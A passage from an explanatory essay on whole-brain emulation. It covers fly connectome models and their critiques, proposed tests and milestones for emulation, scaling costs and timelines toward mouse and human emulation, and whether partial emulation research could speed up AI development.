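Eon acknowledges most of these limits in its technical description. The team chose the links between neurons and movements by hand, and "somewhat arbitrarily". The brain model activates escape neurons in response to an approaching object, but the body can't yet flee. Eon also says its results don't prove that structure alone is enough to recover everything a fly does. Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 study and is now Eon's head of engineering, said in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the system is "not a full blown copy of a fly". As *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit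 fly?* points out, Eon didn't release its code, so outsiders couldn't simply swap in another brain and see what changed.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington built their own system to make this point. Their preprint, *The digital sphinx*, appeared about two weeks after Eon's announcement. It describes a virtual fly body that walked after training, even though it was controlled through the connectome of a roundworm, which has no legs.

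The system has a fixed part and a trained part. Write s(t) for the signals from the fly's body at time t, and r(t) for the activity of the worm's 302 neurons. Then

r(t+1) = F(r(t), s(t)),  leg movements = D(r(t))

F is the worm network, whose parameters never change. D is an artificial neural network that converts the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. Brunton's group trained D by deep reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network by trial and error to earn a higher reward, in this case for matching the walking of real flies. All the learning happened in D, so D could become a walking controller while the worm's neurons supplied it with a varied signal. Engineers call this arrangement reservoir computing and often use a random network as the reservoir. According to the preprint, a random network would have worked equally well here.

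The preprint reports no test of that claim. In comments eLife published with it, reviewers asked for one and suggested replacing the worm connectome with a random network, a shuffled connectome or some other simple system that changes over time. One reviewer pointed out that worms crawl by rhythmic bending, so the trained model might have used a real rhythm in the worm's circuit to time the fly's steps. The worm's wiring would then matter a little, but the model would still not be an emulation of a fly. The same reviewer suspected it would be harder to make a worm connectome produce visual navigation than walking.

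The preprint also doesn't reproduce Eon's method exactly. The Transmitter reports that Eon used deep reinforcement learning to join its components, whereas Eon describes controllers trained by imitation and links set by hand. Still, the sphinx shows that a body can walk convincingly with the wrong animal's brain attached, so walking alone can't identify the brain. Brunton's group knew from the start that their model was biologically absurd. The reviewers also asked what result would have shown the group whether a model with a fly connectome and sensible sensory connections was meaningful, which is harder to answer.

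### The flies that played Doom

Within days of Google's announcement of the male fly connectome in September 2026, programmers had connected it to video games, cars and at least one robot. Alex Wormuth, a software engineer, connected it to the 1990s shooting game Doom. According to Infobae's *Google creó el mapa del cerebro de una mosca* (2026), the brightness of each frame stimulates 3,335 of the model's visual neurons, and the colours stimulate another 811. The program then converts the network's activity into turning, moving and shooting.

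Wormuth also gave the model a way to learn. When the character is hurt, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons. According to PlayGround.ru's *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM*, this changes the strength of nearly 4,200 connections to a neuron in the mushroom body, the part of the brain where real flies form conditioned reflexes. Infobae reports that the character still failed to survive after thousands of rounds. Wormuth says there is no evidence that the model is learning to last longer, and that an earlier version failed his tests for conditioning. The conditioning tests are more informative than the game because biologists know that real flies can pass them.

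Other demonstrations had even less to do with flies. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* describes a clip in which the game character Mario repeatedly takes off and hits a wall. Business Standard's *From dancing to playing poker* (2026) describes a virtual fly that parallel parks after hundreds of failed attempts and another that dances to "YMCA" in response to four tones. The developers mostly describe these projects as jokes.

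Mineault looked at the demonstrations whose source code he could find and concluded that most don't include a full loop from sensation to movement. The developer of a fly that plays the rhythm game Beat Saber said it was overtrained on one song and couldn't play others, and Mineault says the fly makes little use of what it sees. Some projects train a flexible program that sits on top of the connectome. Others adjust the connectome model itself until it gives the desired output. In both cases, Mineault writes, "the connectome is beside the point". He enjoys the projects and thinks some may lead to real science, but he considers a working loop through an intact connectome an unsolved research problem.

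Academic groups use similar training methods. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used the adult fly connectome as the layout of a controller and trained it by deep reinforcement learning to move a simulated fly. The paper reports stable performance on several kinds of locomotion. This shows that a network with the fly's layout can learn to control a fly's body, but not that the trained network works the way a fly's brain does.

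### Predicting the activity of a whole brain

Comparing the model's neurons with a fly's rules out the rule script, which has no neurons. The largest public test of this kind uses a larval zebrafish. For *ZAPBench*, Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025) recorded 71,721 neurons in one six-day-old fish for about two hours, imaging the whole brain every 0.9 seconds. Its head was fixed in a virtual reality setup, but it could move its tail, and the scenery moved according to how hard the fish tried to swim.

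The fish experienced nine kinds of visual scene. For eight of them, modellers can train on 70% of the recording and use another 10% to choose between versions of their model, and the last 20% is for testing. They may not train on the ninth at all. A model receives either the previous 4 images or the previous 256, and has to predict every neuron's activity in the next 32, which is about half a minute. Its score is the mean absolute error:

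MAE = average of |predicted activity − recorded activity|

The average covers all neurons and test moments, and lower is better. Lueckmann and colleagues also calculated two simple baselines. One predicts that each neuron will stay at its recent average, and the other predicts that each neuron will repeat its usual response to the scene being shown.

Most models beat the baselines, though sometimes narrowly. When the models had only four images to work from, 53 of 120 runs beat the second baseline at the end of the half minute. Errors tended to be larger in the pallium, a region probably involved in learning and memory, so a model could have a low average error and still predict poorly in the parts of the brain that matter most for an animal's individuality.

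AI systems now write some of the best entries. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) reports that its system discovered a model that outperformed all the original ones except at predicting one image ahead. On that task, the best model designed by people had an error of 0.0182. *Aster* (2026) reports that another AI system produced a model that matched this error using 190 times less computing power, though this is the developer's own figure.

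An error of 0.0182 is hard to judge because brains are partly random. Even a perfect model would make some errors, and nobody knows how large they would be for this fish. The successful models wouldn't count as emulations, since they don't use the fish's wiring. That may change when the connectome of the same fish is finished. The fish will then be the first vertebrate with both a whole-brain recording and a whole-brain wiring diagram.

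### Accurate predictions from the wrong mechanism

Nobody can check a model's mechanism against the right answer in a real fish, so Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, used a simulated zebrafish that turns to follow moving stripes. It has 36 neural units, and they knew all the connections. They recorded its activity under four patterns of motion, held back the data from one, and had an AI system search for programs that predicted the activity under the other three.

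The best program's error on new recordings of the familiar patterns was almost ten times lower than that of standard forecasting methods, but it did badly on the fourth pattern. It had made little use of the real pathway from early visual units to later ones, and relied on connections among the later units that didn't exist in the simulated fish. It used those units' past activity as a substitute for what the fish was seeing.

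Lueckmann and colleagues then ran the search again with information about the circuit's organisation, including which connections existed but not how strong they were. The best resulting program handled the unfamiliar pattern much better, and its error in describing how the units influenced one another was more than 30 times smaller. It also recovered which connections were excitatory or inhibitory and roughly how strong they were.

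Without visual input, even the fish's own equations predicted its activity less accurately than assuming that activity would stay at its recent average. Activity in the circuit dies away without input, whereas the real recording contained a constant stream of input. A badly designed prediction test could therefore reject a perfect emulation in favor of a crude forecast.

Lueckmann and colleagues recommend giving models the activity of the sensory neurons as an input, and judging them mainly on unfamiliar stimuli or on experiments that disturb the circuit. If a program can get the right answers for the wrong reasons with a simple circuit of 36 fully observed units, the same is likely to happen with noisy recordings of tens of thousands of neurons.

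### Switching neurons on and off

Disturbing the circuit tests whether a model has captured causes or only correlations. Suppose neuron C activates both A and B, which are not connected to each other. A and B will be active together in every ordinary recording, so a model can predict B very well from A. If an experimenter then silences A, the real B will stay active, but this model will wrongly predict that B falls silent.

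One test is to disturb particular neurons and check whether the model predicts the response. Randi and colleagues have done this for most pairs of neurons in a worm's head, and Shiu and colleagues have done it for selected feeding and grooming neurons in flies. In a stricter version, modellers would submit their finished model before anyone chose which neurons to disturb. The scoring would also have to account for the size of each response, because a model that always predicts no response can do well on a yes-or-no score.

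### Shuffled wiring as a control

Shuffling a model's connections tests whether its success depends on the animal's own wiring. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory told The Transmitter that the sphinx lets researchers ask whether a randomly connected connectome could do the same thing. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus said it was unclear whether Eon's model was any more accurate than a random network.

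The result depends on how thoroughly researchers shuffle the connections. Connecting neurons completely at random destroys almost every feature of a brain, so the real connectome should easily outperform this control. A stricter control keeps the number of connections each neuron sends and receives, and changes only its partners. An even stricter control swaps connections only between neurons of the same type. If the real wiring does no better than this last control, the model may have captured what is typical of flies but nothing specific to the scanned fly.

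The shuffled controls also need the same training as the real connectome. If a team spends a month tuning the real connectome and an hour on each shuffled one, the comparison mostly measures tuning effort. If training is equal and the wiring makes no difference, the real connectome would beat all of 99 shuffled copies only 1 time in 100.

If a model outperforms the controls, its wiring contributes something, but even a very incomplete model can outperform them. The fly model of Shiu and colleagues does so for feeding.

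### Trained memories

Sandberg and Bostrom's proposal to train an animal before scanning it can also include a control for luck. Researchers could train ten flies to avoid one of two odours, choosing the odour for each fly by tossing a coin. They would then scan the flies and give the scans to a team that didn't know the results of the coin tosses. Each emulation would have to avoid the right odour. A team that was guessing would get at least nine right with probability

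(10 + 1) / 2¹⁰ = 11/1,024, or about 1%

The test is demanding but narrow, because if the training visibly changed a few synapses in the mushroom body, a program could learn to read the answer from those synapses without simulating the rest of the brain. To rule this out, the judges would need to see the avoidance arise in a running model that also passed the other tests. Preferably, they would also test memories that the team hadn't known it would need to preserve.

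Failure would be harder to interpret. The memory might depend on chemical differences that an electron microscope doesn't show, so a good simulation could fail because the scan was inadequate.

### Expert judges

In 2005 the computer scientist David Harel proposed a version of the Turing test for models of living things. Experts on an organism question both a computer model of it and a laboratory that studies the real organism, then try to tell which answers came from which.

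The difficulty of such a test depends on what the judges can ask for. If they can only watch short videos of walking and grooming, a simulated fly with trained controllers and a rule script might do well. If they can request the response of a particular neuron, or ask what happens after two days without food, they would soon identify any current model. The organisers would also have to delay the model's answers, because a simulation can take minutes to run an experiment that takes a laboratory weeks.

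Expert judges can invent tests the modellers didn't expect. But a pass would hold only for those judges at that time, since better-informed judges might find a difference in the same model a year later. The test also needs enough trials. A judge who guesses 100 times has about a 96% chance of being right between 40 and 60 times, so 55 correct answers would not show that the judges could tell the difference.

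### When is it this fly and not another?

The 2008 criterion for an individual emulation, that it must be closer to its own original than to any other brain, sounds completely sharp. Let E be the emulation of fly A, and let d measure how different two brains are. Then E meets the criterion if

d(E, A) < d(E, X) for every other fly X

The difficulty is in choosing d. Suppose researchers compare flies on two habits, how often they turn left at a junction and how fast they walk. These numbers are invented:

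| | Left turns | Walking speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fly A | 62% | 14 mm/s |
| Fly B | 52% | 11 mm/s |
| Emulation of A | 60% | 11 mm/s |

The emulation differs from fly A by 2 percentage points and 3 mm/s, and from fly B by 8 percentage points, with no difference in speed. If 1 mm/s counts the same as 1 percentage point, the distances are 5 and 8, so the emulation is closer to A and passes. If 1 mm/s counts as 5 points, the distances are 17 and 8, and it is closer to B. The result therefore depends on how the two habits are weighted. The researchers could reasonably scale each habit by how much it normally varies between flies, but another laboratory could reasonably weight the habits by how stable they are in one fly from day to day.

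The choice of tests matters in the same way, because adding a third habit or measuring neural activity instead of behaviour could reverse the result again. A team also can't compare the emulation with every living fly. If the model contained no information specific to A, it would have a 1% chance of passing by luck against 99 other flies and a 0.01% chance against 9,999. But the larger test would also be harder to pass, because some of those flies would be very similar to A.

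Passing this test doesn't guarantee a good model either. If flies A and B are 10 units apart, an emulation of A could be 50 units from A and 51 from B. It would pass because it is closer to A, even though it is far from every real fly. An individual emulation should therefore also meet a standard for the species.

Scanning kills the fly, so researchers have to record everything they will need for the comparison beforehand. They should record it at least twice, to check that two recordings of the same fly are more alike than recordings of different flies. If they aren't, the chosen habits can't identify a fly, and an emulation could pass only by luck.

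The criterion gives a definite answer once a laboratory has fixed the distance measure, the list of tests and the comparison flies. Until then, two laboratories can apply it correctly to the same model and reach different conclusions.

### A draft milestone for the fly

A similar approach works for the species. The main need is a scale whose ends mean something, which ZAPBench lacks because it has only one fish. With several flies, researchers can measure how well one fly's responses predict another's and use that as the standard:

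score = (baseline error − model's error) / (baseline error − other fly's error)

The baseline could be each neuron's average activity. A model that predicts no better than this baseline scores 0, and a model that predicts a fly's activity as well as another fly's activity does scores 1. If the baseline's error is 0.050, the other fly's is 0.020 and the model's is 0.026, the model scores (0.050 − 0.026) / (0.050 − 0.020) = 0.8. An emulation of a particular fly could score above 1 when predicting that fly's activity.

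The comparison flies have to be similar to the modelled one, for example in sex. Infobae reports that 262 cell types occur in only one sex and that 114 others are wired differently in males and females. Comparing a male with a female would increase the comparison fly's error and make the standard too easy to meet. The flies should also be equally hungry, thirsty and rested.

A milestone based on this score might look like the following. All the numbers are illustrative.

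| Test | Illustrative pass mark | Arbitrary choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | 90% of the neurons in the brain and nerve cord | The percentage, and whether to include the nerve cord |
| Neural activity | Score of 0.8 on scenes, odours and tastes withheld from the modellers | The pass mark, the stimuli, and how to average across neurons |
| Switching neurons | Score of 0.7 for 200 cell types chosen after the model is final | The pass mark and the number of cell types |
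| Wiring control | Better than all of 99 shuffled copies with equal training | The number of copies and the kind of shuffle |
| Behaviour | Experts identify the model in no more than 60 of 100 trials, including new situations | The judges, the situations, and what they may ask |
| Learning | Forms a new odour memory and keeps it for a day, within the normal range for flies | The task, the period, and the meaning of "normal" |
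| Individual memory (for an individual emulation only) | Nine of ten trained flies identified correctly | The memory tested and the number of flies |

The rule for averaging scores can matter more than whether the pass mark is 0.75 or 0.8, though it attracts less attention. Suppose a model scores 1 on 80% of the cell types and 0 on the rest. Its average is 0.8, so it passes the activity test, even if the other 20% includes every neuron involved in learning. The same model might fail if the rule also required a score of at least 0.5 for each major region.

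The score also becomes unreliable for neurons whose activity in one fly barely predicts their activity in another. If the baseline error is 0.050 and the other fly's error is 0.048, a model with an error of 0.049 scores 0.5 and one with an error of 0.046 scores 2. Tiny measurement errors would determine the score. Researchers would have to leave out such neurons or record more flies, and choose a cut-off for when to do so.

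Other features of the draft are less arbitrary. Withholding test stimuli, finalising the model in advance and giving the controls equal training all prevent known ways of passing without an emulation. Eon's fly, the sphinx and the fly that plays Beat Saber would fail on most of the list, and changing any of the pass marks by 10% wouldn't make them pass. The exact numbers would matter only for a much better model than any that exists now.

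Passing the test would also require experiments that nobody has done on this scale. The draft calls for matched recordings from several flies, including the nerve cord, and controlled stimulation of 200 cell types. For some years, the shortage of test data may be as serious an obstacle as the quality of the models.

### Writing the question before the answer

Forecasts of when an animal will be emulated need the same details, because they can be scored only if everyone agrees on what happened. David Dalrymple's forecast about the worm seems easy to score, since hardly anyone thinks the problem was solved by 2020. But if the question had asked only for a simulated worm that moves like a real one, a generous judge might have accepted OpenWorm's virtual worm, which can crawl.

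Forecasts about the fly would be harder to resolve. A question asking whether a company would announce a fly upload by the end of 2026 could have resolved positively in March, based on Andregg's post. If the same question had used the draft milestone as its criterion, it would still be open. Only the wording accounts for this difference, so a forecast of "fly emulation by 2035" is of little use unless it specifies the tests, the pass marks and who will hold the withheld data.

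## What an insect emulation would say about mouse and human brains

Suppose a fly model passed every test in the draft milestone. Nick Bostrom, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, thinks people would then know much more about how far away a human emulation was. In chapter 4 of *Superintelligence* (2014), he compares a successful insect emulation to a hilltop from which much of the route still ahead is visible. He thinks a mouse emulation would give an even better view, good enough to estimate the remaining distance very precisely.

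An insect emulation would help predict how hard it is to emulate mouse and human brains only if the work is similar. Scanning a mouse brain is mostly the same job as scanning a fly brain, repeated on far more tissue, so people can estimate its cost by multiplying the cost for a fly. Other parts of the work change in kind as brains get bigger, and a fly emulation would be less useful for predicting those.

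### How much bigger each brain is

From fly to mouse to human, brain volume grows much faster than the number of neurons. The human ratios here are based on a more precise estimate of 86 billion neurons.

| Step | Neurons | Brain volume |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fly to mouse | 500 times | 11,000 times |
| Mouse to human | 1,200 times | 2,700 times |
| Fly to human | 620,000 times | 30 million times |

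The cost of scanning depends mainly on volume, while the computing power needed to run a model depends more on the number of synapses. Volume and synapse count can differ between brain samples by different factors. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, it contains about 120,000 neurons, slightly fewer than a fly's whole brain. But it fills 25 times the volume and has 523 million synapses, about ten times as many.

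Larger brains don't always have more synapses per neuron. One comparison found that neurons in macaque cortex receive two to five times fewer synaptic inputs than mouse neurons, so multiplying mouse figures by 1,200 could overestimate the number of synapses in a human brain.

### The price of a wiring diagram

The storage needed for a scan follows from the volume and the size of a voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel. With two bytes for each voxel,

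storage = 2 bytes × (volume of the brain) / (volume of a voxel)

At a voxel size of 10 nanometres, images of a fly brain take up about 80 terabytes, a mouse brain about 1 million terabytes (an exabyte), and a human brain 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes. Voxels 25 nanometres across would cut these figures by a factor of about 16, but might blur the thinnest branches of neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues also describe a compression method that shrinks electron microscope images by up to 128 times without spoiling the reconstruction.

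Tracing the neurons has cost more than storing the images. The cost per reconstructed neuron fell from about $16,500 for the original worm map to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Mouse neurons are larger and have more branches. In the 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per rodent neuron. He calculates that the full cost would have to fall to $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent for a human to bring a whole connectome to around $1 billion.

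*Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 report from the British medical research charity Wellcome, estimated that a mouse connectome might take 100,000 person-years of proofreading. The fly connectome took 33 person-years, so the mouse would need about 3,000 times as much work for 500 times as many neurons. According to Schons, the report put the cost of imaging at $200–300 million, with 20 electron microscopes running for about five years, and the cost of proofreading at $7–21 billion. The whole project could take 17 years. E11 Bio's (2024) summary of the estimate adds $400 million a year for two years to align the images and trace the neurons automatically. On these figures, proofreading accounts for 86 to 95% of the total cost.

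Three developments have made Schons more optimistic:

- Google Research's tracing program PATHFINDER, released in 2025, reduces human proofreading by a factor of about 80. If that held across a whole mouse brain, the 100,000 person-years would become 1,250.
- Expansion microscopy swells the tissue to as much as 20 times its normal size, so that ordinary light microscopes can show synapses. Researchers can also stain particular proteins, which electron microscopes mostly can't distinguish.
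- E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation, makes neurons produce different combinations of proteins. The combinations work as barcodes, allowing software to match pieces of the same neuron across a gap.

Schons now sees a path to mapping a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, though later in the same essay he says the first one would cost in the low hundreds of millions. Both figures assume that methods tested on small samples will work at full scale. E11 Bio demonstrated its barcodes on about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre, or one part in 44,000 of a mouse brain. Current electron microscope projects aim for 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3% of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that scanning a whole mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 microscopes of the kind one of these projects is using, more than twice Wellcome's number.

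Schons multiplies the mouse cost by 1,000 to estimate that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion. The largest human sample so far is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, which produced 1.4 million gigabytes of images. Software found some 16,000 cells in it, but the original release included only 104 that people had proofread.

### What a working fly would teach

The methods for cutting, imaging and tracing tissue work much the same way across species, so experience with flies should carry over fairly well. A fly emulation would also provide evidence about how much detail an emulation needs. If it worked with simplified neurons, modellers would have good reason to try those neurons in a mouse emulation. If it failed until they added neuropeptides, they would know to look for the mouse's equivalents.

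Zanichelli and colleagues want modellers to use small animals to find a general method for predicting a neuron's behaviour from its structure and molecules. Researchers could develop the method in flies and fish, where they can check it against recordings of most of the brain, and then apply it to a mouse.

How a team built its fly emulation would therefore matter as much as whether the emulation passed. Two teams could get identical scores on the draft milestone using different methods. One might record every cell type and adjust its model until it matched the recordings. The other might predict each cell's properties from the scan and use recordings only to check the results. Both would have emulated a fly, but only the second team's method might work on a brain too large to record. Testing only the finished model can't distinguish these methods, so a better milestone would require teams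 to model some cell types without any recordings of them.

### What changes in a mammal

Because light scatters in brain tissue, microscopes can follow single neurons in a mouse only to a depth of about 1 to 1.5 millimetres. The widest mouse recording that Zanichelli and colleagues describe samples up to a million neurons twice a second, or 2 million measurements a second. Schons calculates that recording all 70 million neurons 200 times a second would require 14 billion measurements a second, 7,000 times as many. He says recording rates have risen about a thousandfold in 40 years. At that pace, recording the whole mouse brain would take roughly 50 more years to achieve, even if light didn't scatter.

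Size is only one of the things that make a brain hard to record. A common kind of laser microscope reaches 0.6 to 0.8 millimetres into mouse tissue but works poorly beyond 0.1 millimetres in an intact fly, because the fly's air-filled breathing tubes distort the light. A worm has few neurons, but as it crawls it bends and swings its head too quickly for current software to track every neuron. So the animals don't get steadily harder to emulate as their brains get larger, and the zebrafish larva may be emulated before the worm.

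Pooling data from several animals may also become harder. Cambridge Network's *Whole brain connectome of fruit fly is most complex brain ever mapped* reports that wiring varies little between flies, with wiring defects in only about 0.5% of neurons, so researchers can measure a type of cell in one fly and use the result in a model of another. But experience changes how mouse brains are wired, and according to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has yet measured how much individual mice differ.

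Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, because modellers will combine data from many individuals. This seems reasonable for insects. A fly emulation assembled from many flies could walk, groom and feed without any particular fly's memories, and biologists would recognise it as a fly. It is less clear what a generic human emulation would be, because much of what matters in people is learned. Its language circuits would have to come from people who had learned particular languages, and averaging those of an English speaker and a Japanese speaker might produce an emulation that could speak neither. Combining data may therefore fail for people unless most of the wiring comes from one person.

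### Why neuron counts are a poor milestone

In November 2009 an IBM team led by Dharmendra Modha announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's cortex. The simulation won the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for high-performance computing. Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain Project, wrote to IBM calling the claim a hoax. The Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as ‘Hoax’ by Rival Scientist* (2009) quotes him saying that the model used only "point neurons", with no branches, no detailed ion channels and "totally trivial synapses". He thought it didn't even reach the level of an ant's brain, according to Popular Science's *Rat Brain Modelers Denounce IBM’s Cat Brain Simulation as “Shameful and Unethical” Hoax* (2009).

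The two men disagreed less about the facts than the word "hoax" suggests. Modha had already said that the model was less powerful than a cat's brain "in terms of function". IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) reports that he kept correcting journalists who called it a cat brain, insisting it was only "cat-scale". It also defends the project as computer science, since the program had to divide its work evenly among 147,000 processors, a real achievement but one that had little to do with cat brains.

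Markram's objection to point neurons can't be the whole explanation, because Shiu and colleagues' fly model uses them too. According to the same IEEE Spectrum article, nobody in 2009 could simulate even a fruit fly reacting to a drink of sugar water. Shiu and colleagues did roughly that 15 years later, with thousands of times fewer neurons than IBM had used. They used an actual fly's wiring and checked the model's predictions against living flies.

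Zanichelli and colleagues describe a larger simulation from 2021 that represented the human cerebellum with 68 billion neurons. Its builders set the connections by statistical rules and tested it on a reflex that moves the eyes. It ran 578 times slower than real time.

In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a whole human brain, on about 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time. They estimated the wiring from brain scans divided into cubes three millimetres wide. At the brain's average density, each cube would contain about 2 million neurons, and the scans can't show which of them connect. The model had about 600 synapses per neuron, which Schons says is five to ten times too few. Its activity correlated at 0.75 with brain scans across the cortex, but the team had adjusted its parameters to match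 such scans.

In November 2025 American and Japanese researchers presented a simulation of the whole mouse cortex on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer. It had about 9 million neurons, each divided into compartments, and 26 billion synapses. It left out the rest of the brain, including the cerebellum, where most of a mouse's neurons are. The researchers also had to estimate much of the wiring, since nobody has a connectome of the whole mouse cortex.

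The mouse cortex model has almost 10,000 times fewer neurons than the Fudan model, so it would look like a step backwards in a ranking by neuron count, even though it represents each neuron in far more detail. The number of neurons in a simulation mainly reflects the computing power available. Schons estimates that simulating a whole mouse brain with simple neurons would take about 20 modern graphics processors, and a human brain about 20,000, which a large data centre could provide. A team with enough money could therefore announce a human-scale simulation at almost any time, regardless of how much progress biologists had made.

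### Fidelity is not capability

Even a perfect fly emulation would have only a fly's abilities. Running it faster would let it do the same things sooner. An inaccurate human emulation would be like an adult brain with faults, not like the brain of a mouse or a young child, and its abilities would depend on those faults.

Small errors can matter a great deal in a long task. If a task has 100 steps, each step has to go right, and each does so with probability p, then

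P(success) = p¹⁰⁰

The model almost never succeeds with p = 0.9, but it succeeds 37% of the time with p = 0.99 and 90% of the time with p = 0.999. A model could therefore improve steadily on every step and still seem useless until quite late. Real brains notice and correct many of their mistakes, so the problem is smaller than the formula implies, but an emulation would have to reproduce that error correction too.

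The type of error also matters. Some people lose a large piece of brain to injury or surgery and can still talk and reason, whereas a general anaesthetic makes a person unconscious without removing any synapses. An emulation missing 1% of its neurons might therefore do better than one that has every neuron but a small error in how they all respond to a chemical, and a single fidelity score could rank the two in the wrong order.

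Someone who watched only what emulations could do would see insect abilities, then mouse abilities, then perhaps a period of human-sized models that were badly confused or had seizures. At the same 99% fidelity, a fly emulation might seem normal while a human emulation couldn't hold a conversation.

### A visible climb or a sudden arrival

Chapter 2 of *Superintelligence* says that clear signs are more likely to precede emulation than AI, because emulation relies more on observable technologies and less on theoretical insight. On this view, people should see emulations of an insect and then a mouse before one of a human.

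In the 1994 essay *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that if people learn to upload human brains before they build human-level AI, there could be a sharp transition to a world dominated by uploads, because uploads would be quick and cheap to copy. He is describing a sharp change in the economy once uploads exist, so there could still be decades of warning beforehand.

The case for a sudden arrival comes from Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016), which says that emulations require fast and cheap computers, detailed brain scans, and good models of each type of brain cell. As with the scanning pipeline, the slowest part determines the timing, and how sudden the arrival would be depends on which of the three is slowest.

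If computers were the slowest technology to develop, researchers would emulate small brains first and larger ones as prices fell. The first human emulations would be slow and very expensive, and people would have plenty of warning. If scanning were the slowest to develop, computers would already be powerful enough, so many copies of the first person scanned could be running soon afterwards. But nobody could hide the preparations. Zanichelli and colleagues compare the facilities needed for a human connectome to semiconductor factories, with thousands of microscopes working in parallel.

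Brain emulation would arrive most suddenly if cell models were developed last. Laboratories might already have scans of fly, mouse and even human brains, but no working emulations. One discovery about how synapses store their strength could then make several emulations work within a few years, not necessarily in order of brain size. An insect emulation would give little warning of mouse or human ones, because it would come at most a few years before them.

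Computing power seems the least likely requirement to be met last, at least if the simulated neurons are simple. The worm shows that the obstacle for small animals is now the cell models and the data needed to set their parameters. For humans, scanning is also an enormous obstacle. This suggests that a convincing insect emulation will arrive fairly abruptly, followed by a slower and more visible effort to scan mammal brains.

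Bostrom's hilltop is a good comparison for the second part. Once an insect emulation worked, people could estimate much of the remaining work in cubic millimetres of brain tissue and in dollars. They still wouldn't know whether a method developed on flies could predict the behaviour of mouse neurons that nobody had recorded. A mouse emulation would be the first real test of that, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect success there to set off massive investment in human emulation. That investment could speed up the remaining work, so even a very good estimate made after the mouse might give the wrong date for human emulation.

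### Current timelines

Schons expects an accurate, well-tested emulation for flies and fish larvae between 2029 and 2034, assuming around $100 million in funding. The Allen Institute, an American research organisation, gave the same range in May 2026, but this isn't independent support, because it was reporting on the work Schons led and one of its scientists is a co-author. Collins's revised estimate from 2018 was about 2038.

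Forecasts of a mouse wiring diagram, or connectome, are easier to find than forecasts of a mouse emulation. In 2023 Wellcome recommended aiming for a whole mouse connectome in 10 to 15 years. The McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, which cites work from 2025, still puts it another 10 to 15 years away. Schons thinks a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, but that it could easily cost ten times as much and take ten years longer. Eon Systems has also named the mouse as a goal.

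Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s, costing tens of billions of dollars, and he allows for a delay of 20 to 50 years. That budget is below the $100 billion he extrapolates for a human connectome alone, so prices would have to fall a long way first. Earlier forecasts are a reason for caution. Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* quotes Markram saying in 2009 that "we can do it in 10 years". Fifteen years later, the Blue Brain Project had modelled only part of a rat's cortex.

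These dates also affect Hanson's scenario, which requires uploads to come before human-level AI. If such AI arrives within the next 10 or 15 years, it will probably come before uploads, unless neuroscience moves much faster than Schons predicts. AI could then speed up emulation, and it already does much of the neuron tracing. But Schons doubts that it would speed up every stage equally, because people still have to fix, stain, cut and image the tissue. Testing would also take time. Scanning destroys the brain, so a team that later found it had not recorded some essential molecule couldn't go back for it. This is a strong reason to emulate a mouse successfully before scanning a person.

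## Whether partial emulations and sub-human AI are dangerous

On Schons's timeline, researchers would emulate flies and fish first, then a mouse, and a person at least a decade later. Some people who worry about AI think the years in between are the dangerous part. They agree that an emulated person could do a lot of good, but expect the unfinished work to help AI developers long before one exists.

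One concern about partial emulation is that it could lead to neuromorphic AI, which uses principles copied from brains without reproducing any particular brain. Researchers would need to solve nearly all the problems of human emulation to get a mind with human values that ran on a computer and might help keep other AI systems under control. If they had solved only between 5% and 95% of the problems, they would still know a good deal about how brains learn, and AI developers could use that knowledge to build something powerful that didn't share human values.

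The percentages aren't measurements. Nobody has a complete list of the problems or an agreed way to weight them. The argument really depends on the order of events, because the harm comes first and happens whether or not the project ever finishes. Let B be the benefit of a trustworthy human emulation, p the probability that the project produces one in time to matter, and C the harm from its partial results. The project is worthwhile only if

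p × B > C

If p is 10%, the benefit has to be more than ten times the harm.

In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom (2014) writes that a very good emulation would keep a person's beliefs, desires and personality, but he expects a cruder technology to come first and produce a "distorted human-ish mind". He thinks that even before then, emulation research would "probably spill over into neuromorphic AI". *Superintelligence*, published the same year, adds that human emulation might not remove the danger from AI even if it came first. Somebody would probably build advanced AI later, so the world would go through two risky transitions instead of one, although the first might leave people better prepared for the second.

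### Would useful pieces come before a whole person?

Neuroscientists already have working models of pieces of brains, such as the fly's visual motion system, but they haven't emulated any whole animal. Some pieces are also harder to model than others. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, distinguishes how a neuron responds to its inputs over milliseconds from how its connections change over hours and days. Biologists understand the first fairly well, but not the second. A human emulation that included only the first might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't learn.

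The idea of a sudden jump has some support. Issawiki's *Discontinuities in usefulness of whole brain emulation technology* quotes a debate in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, who disagree about much else in AI, agree that emulation technology has a very sharp quality threshold, below which an emulation runs badly and just above which it runs well. This claim is about the usefulness of the emulation itself, so it is compatible with the argument about partial success. The builders of an emulation that keeps having seizures may already know how its synapses learn, even though the emulation can't do anyone's job.

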